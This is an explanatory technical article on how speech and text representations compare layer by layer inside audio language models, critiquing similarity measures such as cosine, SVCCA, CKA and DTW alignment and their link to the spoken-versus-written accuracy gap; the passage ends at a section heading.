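# Layer-wise convergence of speech and text representations in audio language models

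## How speech enters a language model

An audio language model is a language model that accepts sound as input, alone or with written text. Developers usually build one by attaching a component to an existing text model that converts sound into vectors the model's layers can process. Spoken and typed questions then pass through the same layers. In the older design, called a cascade, a speech recogniser transcribes the speech and a text model works from the transcript. An audio language model need not produce a transcript, so researchers have studied whether its internal states for a spoken sentence come to resemble those for the same sentence in writing, at what depth this happens, and whether the resemblance contributes to the model's answers.

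### Layers, positions and hidden states

A language model splits written text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, passes this sequence of vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every position in the sequence and adds it to the vector there. The update depends on that vector and, through a mechanism called attention, on the vectors at earlier positions. After the last layer, a final step turns each position's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, with higher scores for tokens that are more likely to come next.

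A hidden state is the vector at one position after one layer. Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, write it $h_i^{(\ell)}$, for position $i$ and layer $\ell$. Qwen-7B, the text model inside the audio model Qwen2-Audio, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, according to *Qwen-Audio* (2023), which describes Qwen2-Audio's predecessor. A 30-token sentence therefore produces 960 hidden states, plus the 30 input vectors, which are often called layer 0.

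Two hidden states from the same layer of a model can be compared because they have the same length and the next layer applies the same weights to both. If a speech vector and a text vector were identical and appeared in identical contexts, every later layer would treat them identically. This reasoning fails for two separately trained models, because the 17th number in one model's vectors does not correspond to the 17th number in the other's. Even within one model, speech and text vectors need not be similar. A space of 4,096 dimensions has enough room to represent speech in one set of directions and text in another, and the model could still answer both correctly if its later layers handled both.

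A typical comparison runs the model twice. *ALAS* (Mousavi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a recording with an instruction, then replaces the recording with its transcript and keeps the instruction the same. It saves every layer's states at the positions that hold the recording in the first run (speech states) and the transcript in the second (text states).

### Continuous vectors from an encoder

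Speech enters a language model in one of two ways. More commonly, the model receives continuous vectors that do not correspond to any entry in its vocabulary. *Voxtral* (2025) describes the usual three parts: an encoder that turns sound into vectors, an adapter that shortens the encoder's output, and a language model that produces text.

Qwen2-Audio, described in the *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), is a simple example. It first converts the recording into a spectrogram, which gives the energy in 128 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. An encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, then turns the spectrogram into 50 vectors a second. A pooling step halves the number of vectors, leaving one for every 40 milliseconds. Each remaining vector takes up a position in the language model's input sequence, as a token vector does. The model's frame rate, the number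 of speech positions per second, is therefore 25 hertz (Hz). Mousavi and colleagues class this design as having no learned adapter, because the pooled Whisper output goes straight into Qwen-7B.

Qwen2.5-Omni keeps the 40-millisecond step and adds a learned adapter. According to the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the developers held the language model fixed while they trained the adapter and then the encoder. Afterwards, they trained everything together.

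*SALMONN* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) runs two encoders in parallel, Whisper for speech and BEATs for other sounds, and joins their outputs frame by frame at 50 Hz. Its adapter, a small transformer called a Q-Former, divides the result into windows of 17 frames, about a third of a second each, and condenses each window into a single vector. The encoders and the 13-billion-parameter language model stay frozen. Training changes only the adapter and a small set of extra weights inside the language model, together about 0.24% of all parameters.

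Nothing in this kind of training directly rewards a resemblance between speech states and text states. Chu and colleagues train their model to maximise

$$P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \mathrm{Encoder}_\phi(a)),$$

the probability of the next text token $x_t$ given the preceding text and the encoded audio $a$. Any internal arrangement that yields the right text satisfies this objective. But Whisper learned its task from transcribed speech, so the vectors it hands on may already carry much of the wording. If speech states then turn out to resemble text states, part of the credit may belong to the encoder and not to the language model's own layers.

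### Speech units in the vocabulary

The other route converts speech into tokens that the model processes like text. *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models* (Maimon, Hassid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the SIMS models do this. The HuBERT encoder turns the recording into a sequence of vectors, k-means clustering sorts these vectors into a fixed number of groups, and the group's number replaces each vector. These numbers, called speech units, join the text tokens in the vocabulary, and each gets its own starting vector, which the model has to learn.

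Nguyen, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Spirit LM*, extend the text model Llama 2 with 501 such units. When a unit repeats consecutively, they keep one copy. In their example, a sentence begins with the written words "the cat", continues with units for the spoken words "sat on", and ends with the written words "the mat". Training on sequences that switch between text and speech is called interleaving, and SIMS uses it too.

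A HuBERT unit labels a short stretch of sound and has no spelling or meaning of its own. HuBERT learns from audio without transcripts, so any similarity to text that appears later in the model is harder to attribute to the encoder. By contrast, the OpenMOSS team's *MOSS-Speech* (2025) describes units from an encoder trained only for speech recognition, which uses transcripts.

The routes also differ at the output. Qwen2-Audio produces only text, and its training loss is computed only on text. Qwen2.5-Omni can also produce speech, but a separate network, the Talker, generates it from the main network's states. Spirit LM, SIMS and MOSS-Speech predict speech units directly, so their last layers must turn a speech state into a prediction of the next unit. Speech and text representations in these models may therefore move apart near the output, even if they converge in earlier layers.

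### Ten seconds of speech

Speech takes up many more positions than the same words in writing. Adults read aloud at about 160 words a minute and talk about their daily lives at 176 to 180, according to *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate when Adults Read*. At those rates, a ten-second sentence holds 27 to 30 words. In *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?*, Ye, Tan and colleagues (2026) count 3.32 text tokens per second, or 33 in ten seconds, over the 960 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. The paired training data for Spirit LM contain 1.4 billion text tokens for 111,000 hours of speech, or 3.5 a second.

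The amount of speech each position covers depends on the model. Qwen's frame rate has halved twice since Qwen2.5-Omni. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) gives 80 milliseconds per position, and the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives 160. For Spirit LM and SIMS, the rate varies with the recording, and the averages below are the number of units in each model's training data divided by the data's duration.

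| Input | Positions per second | Positions in ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni | 25 | 250 |
| SIMS | about 19 | about 190 |
| Spirit LM | about 17.5 | about 175 |
| Voxtral, MOSS-Speech, Qwen3-Omni | 12.5 | 125 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | 6.25 | about 63 |
| SALMONN | about 3 | about 30 |
| Written transcript | 3.3 to 3.5 | 33 to 35 |

At 25 Hz, there are seven or eight speech positions for every text token. At SALMONN's rate, the two sequences are about equally long, but they still do not align because each SALMONN window covers a fixed length of time, regardless of word boundaries. One window can hold the end of one word and the start of the next.

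Speech takes up more positions than the same words in text, so the twelfth speech position does not naturally correspond to the twelfth text position. To compare the two sets of states, researchers can average over the whole utterance, which discards word order, or match positions by time or similarity, which introduces matching errors. The extra length may also reduce the model's accuracy; Ye and colleagues attribute part of the accuracy drop on speech to it.

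### The shared-middle pattern

Convergence here means that speech states become more similar to the text states of their own transcript than to those of other text. The comparison with other text is essential because all the states in a layer may share a large component, which would make any recording look close to any sentence. Mousavi and colleagues guard against this by also scoring each recording against the transcript of a different recording.

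In the shared-middle pattern, inputs of different kinds start apart in the early layers, become similar in the middle ones, and may separate again near the output. The OpenMOSS team found a clear case while designing MOSS-Speech. In a 28-layer model, the similarity between spoken sentences and their transcripts rose through the first 11 layers, fluctuated over the next 14 and fell in the last three. The team therefore split its new 36-layer model near the top. After the shared layers, one stack of four layers predicts text and a parallel stack of four predicts speech. However, the layer-by-layer comparison covers only five utterances, so it illustrates the pattern but doesn't firmly establish it.

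Other researchers have reported something similar for images and for different written languages. The semantic hub hypothesis generalises from such findings, proposing that models represent inputs of every kind in a common space in their middle layers. Speech allows a stricter test than images because a recording has a transcript with the same words in the same order, while a photograph has no single correct caption. But this close match also makes a positive result harder to interpret. Many audio language models learn partly from transcription, and that training alone might bring their representations of speech and text together. Finding a shared space for speech and text would therefore not show whether it arises for any input that carries meaning or only where the encoder and the training data have pushed speech towards text.

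### The modality gap

One might expect a model that converts speech into something like text to answer spoken and written questions equally well. Often it does not. The modality gap is the accuracy a model loses when the same question is spoken instead of written. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, compute it over $N$ paired questions as

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(t_i - s_i),$$

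where $t_i$ is 1 if the model answers the written version of question $i$ correctly and 0 if not, and $s_i$ is the same for the spoken version.

The gap varies widely among current models. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) compares success rates in ten languages when models receive either the audio or a reference transcript. With audio, Muse-Spark loses 25 to 35 percentage points in every language, Gemini 3.1 Pro loses 3 to 15, and Qwen3.8 stays within about 3. Evidently, a model can take in sound directly without a large gap.

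The gap between speech and text performance also varies by task. *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that most of the gap for a Qwen model and Phi-4 comes from one task, "web of lies", in which the model must track who is telling the truth through a chain of statements. Both models perform at chance on the spoken version, while accuracy on the written version reaches 91.6%. Without that task, Phi-4's gap shrinks from 13.1 points to 3.9, and the Qwen model does slightly better on speech than on text.

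Misheard words do not seem to explain all of the gap between written and spoken accuracy. Hsu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Omni on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks that includes web of lies, and it answered 72.7% of written questions correctly and 59.9% of spoken ones. When they transcribed the same audio and gave the model the transcript, a method called a cascade, it answered 67.4% correctly, so the recordings contained usable information that the model missed when it answered directly from speech. On a second benchmark, SpeechMMLU, the cascade instead scored 11 points below direct speech. Hsu and colleagues caution that a cascade changes the format of the question as well as introducing transcription errors, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

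### Likeness, decodability and use

The statement that speech "becomes text" inside a model can mean three different things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Convergence can mean that speech and text states are similar. Researchers test this geometrically, for example by measuring the angle between a speech vector and a text vector. The similarity can be coarse, since the averaged vectors of two utterances may lie close together because the utterances share a topic, even if no single word can be recovered from the speech states.

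Convergence can also mean that words can be decoded from speech states alone. The speech and text states need not be similar overall, because a simple classifier needs only a few directions in which words differ consistently. The rest of the vector may be nothing like text. Successful decoding shows that the information is present and accessible. Sternberg and colleagues, whose own evidence is of this kind, state that it does not show that the model uses that information.

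In its strongest sense, convergence means that the model uses the text-like states to reach its answer. Hsu and colleagues show why similarity between speech and text states is not enough to establish this. In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, the states are similar in the middle layers, but the late layers separate the right answer from the alternatives to different degrees for speech and text. To test whether a model uses the text-like states, researchers must alter them and check whether the answer changes as predicted. A model might form something close to a transcript in its middle layers as a by-product and base its answer on other information. Erasing the transcript would then leave the answer unchanged.

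## Similarity of whole utterances, layer by layer

The simplest way to compare a spoken sentence with its transcript is to average. At each layer, researchers average all the speech states into one vector and all the text states into another, then measure how similar the two vectors are. This averaging is known as mean pooling. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Modality Gap*, write the averages at layer $\ell$ as

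$$\bar{h}^s_\ell = \frac{1}{T_s}\sum_{i=1}^{T_s} h^s_{\ell,i}, \qquad \bar{h}^t_\ell = \frac{1}{T_t}\sum_{j=1}^{T_t} h^t_{\ell,j},$$

where $T_s$ is the number of speech positions and $T_t$ the number of text tokens.

Each average is a single vector of the usual size, however many positions the speech or text takes up, which is why Ye and colleagues use such averages in a training loss. But averaging loses most information about word order. At layer 0, where each vector depends only on its own token, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have identical averages. In later layers the states also reflect the preceding words, so the averages differ, though perhaps not by much. Pauses also affect the average, because a silent position counts as much as a spoken one.

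### Direction and distance

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between their end points:

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x^\top y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}, \qquad d(x,y) = \|x-y\|.$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Unlike distance, it ignores the vectors' lengths.

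Two vectors can therefore become more similar in direction while moving further apart. Suppose that in an early layer the speech average is (1, 0) and the text average is (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, their cosine is 0.6 and their distance is 0.89. In a later layer they might be (10, 0) and (7.2, 5.4), with lengths 10 and 9. The cosine is now 0.8, but the distance has grown to 6.1. The general relation is

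$$d(x,y)^2 = \|x\|^2 + \|y\|^2 - 2\,\|x\|\,\|y\|\cos(x,y),$$

so longer vectors are further apart unless they point in exactly the same direction and have the same length.

Hidden states often get longer with depth, as the layers' updates accumulate. In LLaMA-Omni, an audio model built on Llama 3.1, Hsu and colleagues measured typical lengths of about 5 at layer 8 and 40 to 45 at the last layer. Two vectors of length 5 with a cosine of 0.6 are 4.5 apart, while two of length 42 are 27 apart even with a higher cosine of 0.8.

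Each layer rescales its input before using it, which reduces the effect of this growth on the model. After rescaling, the lengths in LLaMA-Omni stay between about 20 and 35 in all but the first few layers. In Qwen2-Audio, the raw speech states are up to 45 times as long as the text states, but after rescaling the two differ in length by at most 25%. A growing distance is therefore poor evidence that the model is treating speech and text more differently.

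### SVCCA and an early dip

Cosine similarity makes sense only if the two vectors use the same coordinates. In *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2024) wanted to include models that process speech and text in separate networks, so they used singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). SVCCA compares two sets of vectors, each with one vector per sentence.

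The method first finds the directions in which each set varies most and keeps enough to cover a chosen share of the variance, here 90%. It then finds a weighted sum of the speech directions and a weighted sum of the text directions that rise and fall together across the sentences. It repeats this for further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with those already found. The SVCCA score is the average correlation across the pairs and lies between 0 and 1.

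A high SVCCA score means that differences between sentences in speech correspond to differences between the same sentences in text, but the speech and text vectors don't have to point in similar directions. If the text vectors were the speech vectors rotated by 90 degrees, SVCCA would give a score of 1, while the cosine of every matched pair would be 0. A later layer that applied the same weights to both would produce very different outputs from them.

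Lee and colleagues took 251 sentences in each of 30 languages from FLEURS, a collection of recorded sentences with transcripts, and averaged the states of each sentence. They studied three models. SeamlessM4T is a translation system, and SONAR produces sentence embeddings, which are single vectors representing whole sentences. Both have separate encoders for speech and text, each with 24 layers. The third model, the 7-billion-parameter version of SALMONN, processes speech and text through the same 32 layers, so only its results bear directly on whether a language model's shared layers make speech and text representations more similar.

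In all three models, similarity dipped in the first layers and then rose. In SALMONN, it then flattened and fell slightly in the last layers. Lee and colleagues suggest that the early layers do processing specific to speech or to text, and that SALMONN's last layers diverge from the shared representation because they have to produce text. They did not test either explanation.

SALMONN's curve somewhat resembles the shared-middle pattern, but the way the similarity was measured might explain it. The model accepts text only together with audio, so Lee and colleagues fed it both in one input and separated the states afterwards. Whichever came second, the recording or the transcript, could have taken in content from the first through attention, and that alone might have increased the similarity. Separate runs would have ruled this out.

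The baseline is also weak. Lee and colleagues compared their scores with those for random vectors of the same size. SVCCA searches for correlations, and with only 251 sentences it will find some by chance. If the speech and text sets together keep more than 250 directions, at least one correlation is exactly 1, even if the sentences are unrelated. The number of directions needed to cover 90% of the variance can change from layer to layer, which could account for part of the curve's shape. Random vectors vary about equally in every direction, so they do not reproduce those changes.

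Shuffling the pairs would give a better baseline, since it keeps the real vectors and breaks only the link between each recording and its transcript. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026), which applies SVCCA to pairs of text embedding models, includes such a control. Caution is also warranted for SALMONN in particular, because when Mousavi and colleagues matched individual positions in that model and swapped in the wrong transcripts, they found no signal specific to the correct transcript.

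### Cosine and distance rise together

Xiang and colleagues trained their own models and ran speech and text through them separately. They attached Whisper and a small adapter to each of four text models: Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The adapter shortens Whisper's output to a fifth of its length, leaving ten positions per second of audio.

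Xiang and colleagues trained each model in two ways. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the language model's weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps those weights fixed and trains small additional matrices, which had 9 to 20 million parameters in these models. The training data were 637,283 requests in synthetic speech, totaling 1,604 hours, each paired with a written reply. They evaluated five checkpoints, or snapshots of the weights, from each of the eight training runs.

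On 4,947 test items from the VoiceBench benchmark, the cosine between the speech average and the text average rose with depth in every run. Later checkpoints had higher cosines at all layers. Distance also rose with depth, slowly in the early layers and faster in the deep ones. Qwen2-Audio, which other developers trained with a different procedure, showed the same two trends.

In these curves, the cosine keeps climbing into the deepest layers, without the separation near the output seen in the shared-middle pattern. Hsu and colleagues also found a late rise in Qwen2-Audio using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar two sets of vectors are in their internal geometry. CKA stayed at or below 0.07 on SpeechMMLU and 0.13 on BIG-Bench Hard in the middle layers, then reached 0.45 and 0.66 at the last layer.

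Xiang and colleagues interpret the growing distance as a divergence in magnitude that preserves what is distinctive about speech and text, but the distances alone don't show this. If both vectors doubled in length and kept the same angle, their distance would double without any new difference between them. Showing that magnitudes diverge requires comparing the vectors' lengths.

Hsu and colleagues measured lengths of about 535 to 553 for speech states and 675 to 718 for text states at MiniCPM-o's last layer. Two vectors of lengths 544 and 696 would be 152 apart if they pointed the same way and 418 apart if their cosine were 0.8. In the second case, most of the distance would come from the angle between them, whose effect on distance grows with the vectors' lengths.

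### The correlation with the modality gap

Xiang and colleagues also asked whether models with more similar speech and text states lose less accuracy on speech. For each checkpoint, they averaged the cosine similarity over all layers and compared it with the modality gap on VoiceBench. Under LoRA, higher similarity was associated with a smaller gap, and a linear fit explained 75% of the variation in the gap ($R^2 = 0.75$). Under full fine-tuning, a linear fit explained 39%.

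Distance showed a clear relation only within each model family. Under LoRA, $R^2$ was 0.64 for the Qwen models and 0.88 for the Llama models. Under full fine-tuning, it was 0.27 for Qwen and 0.53 for Llama.

The points behind the $R^2$ of 0.75 are not independent. The 20 LoRA checkpoints come from only four training runs, and within each run similarity rises while the gap shrinks. In the LoRA run for Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the gap fell from 40.9 points after 2,000 training steps to 19.0 after 10,000. Any quantity that changed steadily during training would correlate with the gap, including the number of steps. A smaller gap can also partly reflect a lower text score. In the same run, the speech score rose from 34.2 to 51.0, but the text score fell from 75.1 to 70.0.

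Xiang and colleagues suggest that $R^2$ is lower under full fine-tuning because LoRA preserves the model's original text representations, whereas full fine-tuning may overfit and obscure the relation. The lower $R^2$ may also reflect the narrower range of the gaps, which run from 9 to 23 points under full fine-tuning and from 16 to 53 under LoRA. When the outcome varies less, the same amount of noise produces a lower $R^2$.

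The correlation also can't be attributed to the middle layers in particular, because the similarity score is an average over the whole model. A stronger test would be to train many models independently, compare them at the same stage, and check which layers' similarity predicts the gap.

### Why one curve falls

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report the opposite trend in *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models*. They studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Phi-4-Multimodal as part of work on a training method that rewards similarity between speech and text runs. On two question-answering benchmarks, the cosine similarity between the runs falls with depth both before and after this training, although the training raises it at every layer.

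Wang and colleagues measured states at different positions from Xiang and colleagues, so their results may not conflict. Wang and colleagues' main text describes the curve as comparing average states from correct speech and text answers. According to the more detailed appendix, they had the model reason to an answer from the written question, then supplied the same response tokens after both the spoken and the written question. They compared the states from the two runs at each response token and averaged the cosine similarities.

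The response tokens are written text in both runs, so each token has the same vector at layer 0 and the cosine there is 1, the maximum. In later layers, attention brings in information from the question, and the states can start to differ. Any change from the starting value must therefore be a fall. Wang and colleagues say that the downward trend is natural in this setting and that the important result is the separation between training methods.

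The curve therefore shows how much the form of the question affects the processing of identical text that follows it. It doesn't compare speech states with text states. A single model could show both Xiang and colleagues' rise at the question positions and Wang and colleagues' fall at the answer positions.

How the test items were selected may add a smaller difference. Xiang and colleagues used all their test items, whereas Wang and colleagues' main text refers to correct answers. Leaving out questions that the model misheard or misunderstood would probably raise the similarity, but it seems unlikely to turn a rising curve into a falling one.

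### What all the states have in common

A more serious problem for the rising curves is that all the states in a layer can share a very large component. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports average cosines above 0.90 between unrelated written questions in several Qwen models. Speech encoders also show the effect, to very different degrees. In *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025), randomly paired wav2vec2 states have an average cosine of 0.46. *The False Resonance* (2026) finds cosines of 0.92 to 0.98 between random recordings in emotion2vec, an encoder for emotional speech.

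Mean pooling makes the problem worse. Suppose every state in a layer is the sum of a common vector and an individual vector of equal length, and the individual vectors point in unrelated directions. Two single states then have a cosine of about 0.5. Averaging 30 states from each of two utterances mostly cancels out the individual vectors and leaves the common one, so the cosine between the averages is about 0.97, even if the utterances have no content in common. States within a real utterance resemble one another, so less cancels out, but pooling still biases the cosine upward.

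To measure convergence, one therefore has to subtract the similarity of mismatched pairs. For $N$ utterances, with $\bar{h}^s_{\ell,i}$ now standing for the speech average of utterance $i$, the corrected score at layer $\ell$ is

$$C_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\cos(\bar{h}^s_{\ell,i},\bar{h}^t_{\ell,i}) - \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(\bar{h}^s_{\ell,i},\bar{h}^t_{\ell,j}).$$

Suppose matched pairs have a cosine of 0.40 in an early layer and mismatched pairs 0.20, and in a late layer the figures are 0.90 and 0.88. The cosine for matched pairs has more than doubled, but its margin over mismatched pairs, which is the part specific to the right transcript, has fallen from 0.20 to 0.02.

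Subtraction also has a problem, because a baseline of 0.88 leaves little room for matched pairs to score higher. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* includes a version that divides the difference by the room left, which is 1 minus the baseline. In the example, the scores become 0.25 and 0.17, a much smaller decline. *The False Resonance* instead subtracts the dataset's average vector from every vector before computing the cosine. *MOSS-Speech* normalises its layer scores against text that does not match the speech.

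Xiang and colleagues made no such correction. Their cosine similarity could rise with depth because speech states come to resemble those of their own transcripts, or because all states in the deeper layers share a larger common component. They also found that speech positions line up in order with text tokens, which suggests that some of the similarity is word-specific, but this does not show how much of the rise with depth is word-specific.

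The common component can dominate the similarity scores. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared recordings with short written descriptions, such as an angry voice with "The speaker feels angry", in three audio language models. It used four sets of labels (emotions, genders, spoken languages and animal sounds) and computed the cosine for every combination of audio label and text label. Whether the labels matched explained less than 2% of the variation in the cosines for emotions, genders and spoken languages, and at most 9.7% for animal sounds. Between 88% and 100% of the variation came from some labels being more similar than others to every label in the other modality.

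Lin and colleagues averaged the activations of neurons inside the layers and concatenated them across the whole model, so their figures do not apply directly to hidden states and transcripts. But they show that a real correspondence can exist even when the cosine signal is weak. When they compared only the neurons most specific to each label, usually the top 100 or 200, matching explained 9% to 92% of the variation in how much the sets overlapped. The neurons that matter for a given comparison may be too few to affect the cosine of the whole vector.

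### Looking for a peak in the middle

A study can reveal a peak in the middle layers only if it compares speech states with text states from separate runs, at every depth, and accounts for mismatched sentences. Wang and colleagues' curve starts at its maximum, so it cannot show such a peak. Xiang and colleagues could have detected a peak in the raw cosine but found none, though the part of the cosine specific to the transcript might still peak earlier. Lee and colleagues' curve for SALMONN drops slightly near the end, but the joint input and the random baseline make the drop hard to interpret.

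Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Inner Speech-Text Alignment for LLM-based Speech Translation*, compared recordings with mismatched transcripts as well as matching ones. They trained models with SALMONN's design, using either Vicuna-13B or Qwen2-7B as the language model, and tested them on 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings and their transcripts. At every layer, they ranked all 1,000 transcripts by distance from each recording.

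They measured the Wasserstein distance between the speech and text vectors without averaging the states first. This distance is the smallest total squared Euclidean distance needed to move the whole set of speech vectors onto the set of text vectors. They then averaged 1 divided by the rank of the correct transcript, a score called the mean reciprocal rank. The score is 1 if the correct transcript always comes first and about 0.0075 if the ranking is random.

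With Vicuna, the score was above 0.5 from layer 0 to layer 5 and about chance (below 0.01) from layer 6 onwards. With Qwen2, only layers 0 and 1 scored high. This is close to the opposite of the shared-middle pattern, since speech is matched to its transcript best right after it enters the model.

However, the result depends heavily on the choice of distance measure. A transcript whose vectors are short could be closest to nearly every recording, regardless of its content. The abrupt fall between layers 5 and 6 also looks more like a change in the size of the vectors than a sudden loss of content, since a layer only adds an update to its input. Ranking by cosine similarity, with the common component removed, might give different results.

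Hsu and colleagues ran a check closer to the one needed. They took one state per question, from the end of its content, and computed CKA across 100 questions. They then repeated the calculation 20 times, pairing each spoken question with a non-matching written question from the same category or subject. For each speech layer, they used the best-matching text layer and measured how much similarity rose from the early to the middle layers.

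In Qwen2.5-Omni, the rise for correct pairs exceeded the rise for wrong pairs by 0.030 on SpeechMMLU and 0.008 on BIG-Bench Hard. In MiniCPM-o, the differences were 0.052 and −0.003. Hsu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these figures. They call the support mixed, since only Qwen2.5-Omni on SpeechMMLU met all three of their criteria, which also covered how many text layers matched each speech layer well. The check also doesn't cover any decline after the middle layers. Their evidence for a rise in the middle layers is much clearer when they match speech to text position by position.

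## Similarity word by word, layer by layer

To test whether the speech states for "cat" resemble the text state for "cat", researchers have to decide which speech positions belong to which text token, because an average over the whole utterance cannot show similarity for individual words. A drawn-out word takes up more positions than a quick one, and nothing in the input marks word boundaries. The matching method can also raise or lower the measured similarity.

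### Matching speech positions to words

The most independent method takes word times from a speech recogniser. Mousavi and colleagues run Whisper on each recording to get each word's start and end times, then assign each speech position to the word whose interval contains it. If the tokenizer has split the word into several tokens, they assign the position to the first one. Because the times come from outside the audio language model, the matching cannot be biased towards pairs that happen to have similar hidden states. This method may understate the similarity, though, if the model represents a word mainly at positions after the word has ended.

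Nguyen and colleagues compare all the speech positions of a word with all its text tokens and keep only the highest similarity, so the matching content can be anywhere in the word. But taking the maximum biases the result upward, and the bias grows with the number of pairs. A word with eight speech units and two text tokens has 16 pairs, and the highest of 16 random values is well above their average.

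Dynamic time warping (DTW) matches speech states to text states without word timestamps. It uses only the hidden states, and its only constraint is that the match must keep the words in order. Suppose five speech positions cover "the cat sat". In the table below, the first number in each cell is the cosine similarity between a speech state and a text state, and the number in brackets is a running total.

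| Speech position | the | cat | sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 (0.6) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 (0.9) | 0.5 (1.1) | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 (1.0) | 0.7 (1.8) | 0.3 (1.4) |
| 4 | 0.5 (1.5) | 0.4 (2.2) | 0.3 (2.1) |
| 5 | 0.2 (1.7) | 0.1 (2.3) | 0.8 (3.0) |

If every position simply took its most similar token, position 4 would go back to "the" after positions 2 and 3 had gone to "cat". DTW forbids this. In a simple version, each speech position gets exactly one token, as in *DTW-Align* (2025), a method for speech translation, and the next position either keeps that token or moves on to the following one. With $M_{i,j}$ for the cosine between position $i$ and token $j$, the running total is

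$$D_{i,j} = M_{i,j} + \max(D_{i-1,j},\; D_{i-1,j-1}).$$

For position 3 and "cat", the better predecessor is position 2 with "cat", so the total is 0.7 + 1.1 = 1.8. The best path ends at position 5 with "sat", with a total of 3.0. Tracing the choices backwards shows that position 1 matches "the", positions 2 to 4 match "cat" and position 5 matches "sat". The usual score is the average cosine along the path, here 0.60. *Phoneme- and Word-Level Metrics Using Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Forced Alignment Evaluation* (2026) uses this average to compare two recordings of the same word, and credits DTW to Sakoe and Chiba (1978).

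*Anatomy of the Modality Gap* (Hsu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the first version of *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, also lets one speech position match several tokens, which adds $D_{i,j-1}$ to the options inside the maximum. In the example, every extra cell adds a positive number, so the path with the highest total, 3.6, now has seven cells and matches positions 2 and 4 to two words each. The average along the path falls to 0.51. Minimising a distance instead of maximising a similarity favours short paths.

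DTW returns a path even for an unrelated recording and sentence. The 15 cosines in the table average 0.35, well below the 0.60 on the chosen path, but DTW would also find a path above the average in a table of random numbers. A DTW score therefore needs a baseline as much as a whole-utterance cosine does.

### Spirit LM and the ends of words

Nguyen and colleagues published the first such result, for Spirit LM, in 2024. The maximum similarity between the spoken and written forms of the same word rises from layer 2 to layer 20 of the model's 32 layers. It does not rise in a comparison model trained without interleaved data. The maximum is taken over the same pairs in both models, so its upward bias cannot explain the difference between them. A component shared by all states could still explain part of the difference if interleaving makes that component grow.

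Similarity was highest towards the end of each word, between the last text tokens and the late speech units. This is expected of a model that processes its input from left to right, because the speech and text states both have access to the whole word only near its end. After the opening sounds of "catalogue", the word could still be "cat", and the first text token of a long word can be just as ambiguous. A method that weights every speech position in a word equally, as time-based matching does, would make this pattern appear weaker.

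### Matches that fall in order

For each text token $j$ at layer $\ell$, Xiang and colleagues pick the speech position $i_j^*$ with the highest cosine similarity, wherever it lies in the recording. They then check whether later tokens match later positions, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order agrees perfectly and about 0 if there is no relation. In the table above, "the" matches position 1, "cat" matches 3 and "sat" matches 5, so the correlation is 1.

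Across the models they trained, the mean correlation at the end of training was 0.85 when they picked positions by cosine similarity and 0.70 when they picked them by smallest Euclidean distance. Both measures gave the same position for 59% of tokens. The order generally became cleaner during training, although nothing in the training objective required it. Qwen2-Audio reached 0.79 with cosine similarity and 0.76 with Euclidean distance.

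These correlations are more convincing than a high DTW score, because DTW forces the match into order and this method does not. But position alone could also produce them, since hidden states can carry information about how far into the input they are. If the states late in a recording resembled the states late in any text, the picks would run in order even with the wrong transcript. Xiang and colleagues do not report a comparison with wrong transcripts. They also track the correlation across training checkpoints, not layers, so it does not show that the match occurs in the middle of the network.

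Their Alignment Path Score (APS) averages the similarities of the chosen pairs over all $T_t$ tokens and all $L$ layers:

$$\mathrm{APS} = \frac{1}{L\,T_t}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{T_t}\cos\!\left(h^s_{\ell,i_j^*},\, h^t_{\ell,j}\right).$$

Under LoRA, a linear fit on APS explained 81% of the variation in the modality gap, compared with 75% for the whole-utterance cosine. With distance in place of cosine, the figure rose from 64% to 72% for the Qwen models and from 88% to 95% for the Llama models. Under full fine-tuning, APS did no better than the whole-utterance measure. The improvement under LoRA is too small to support Xiang and colleagues' conclusion that word-level alignment is the key mechanism of speech understanding in these models. It is based on the same 20 checkpoints from four training runs, and a difference of six points in $R^2$ could easily come from APS ignoring pauses,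 which are unlikely to be the best match for any token.

### A diagonal that appears and fades

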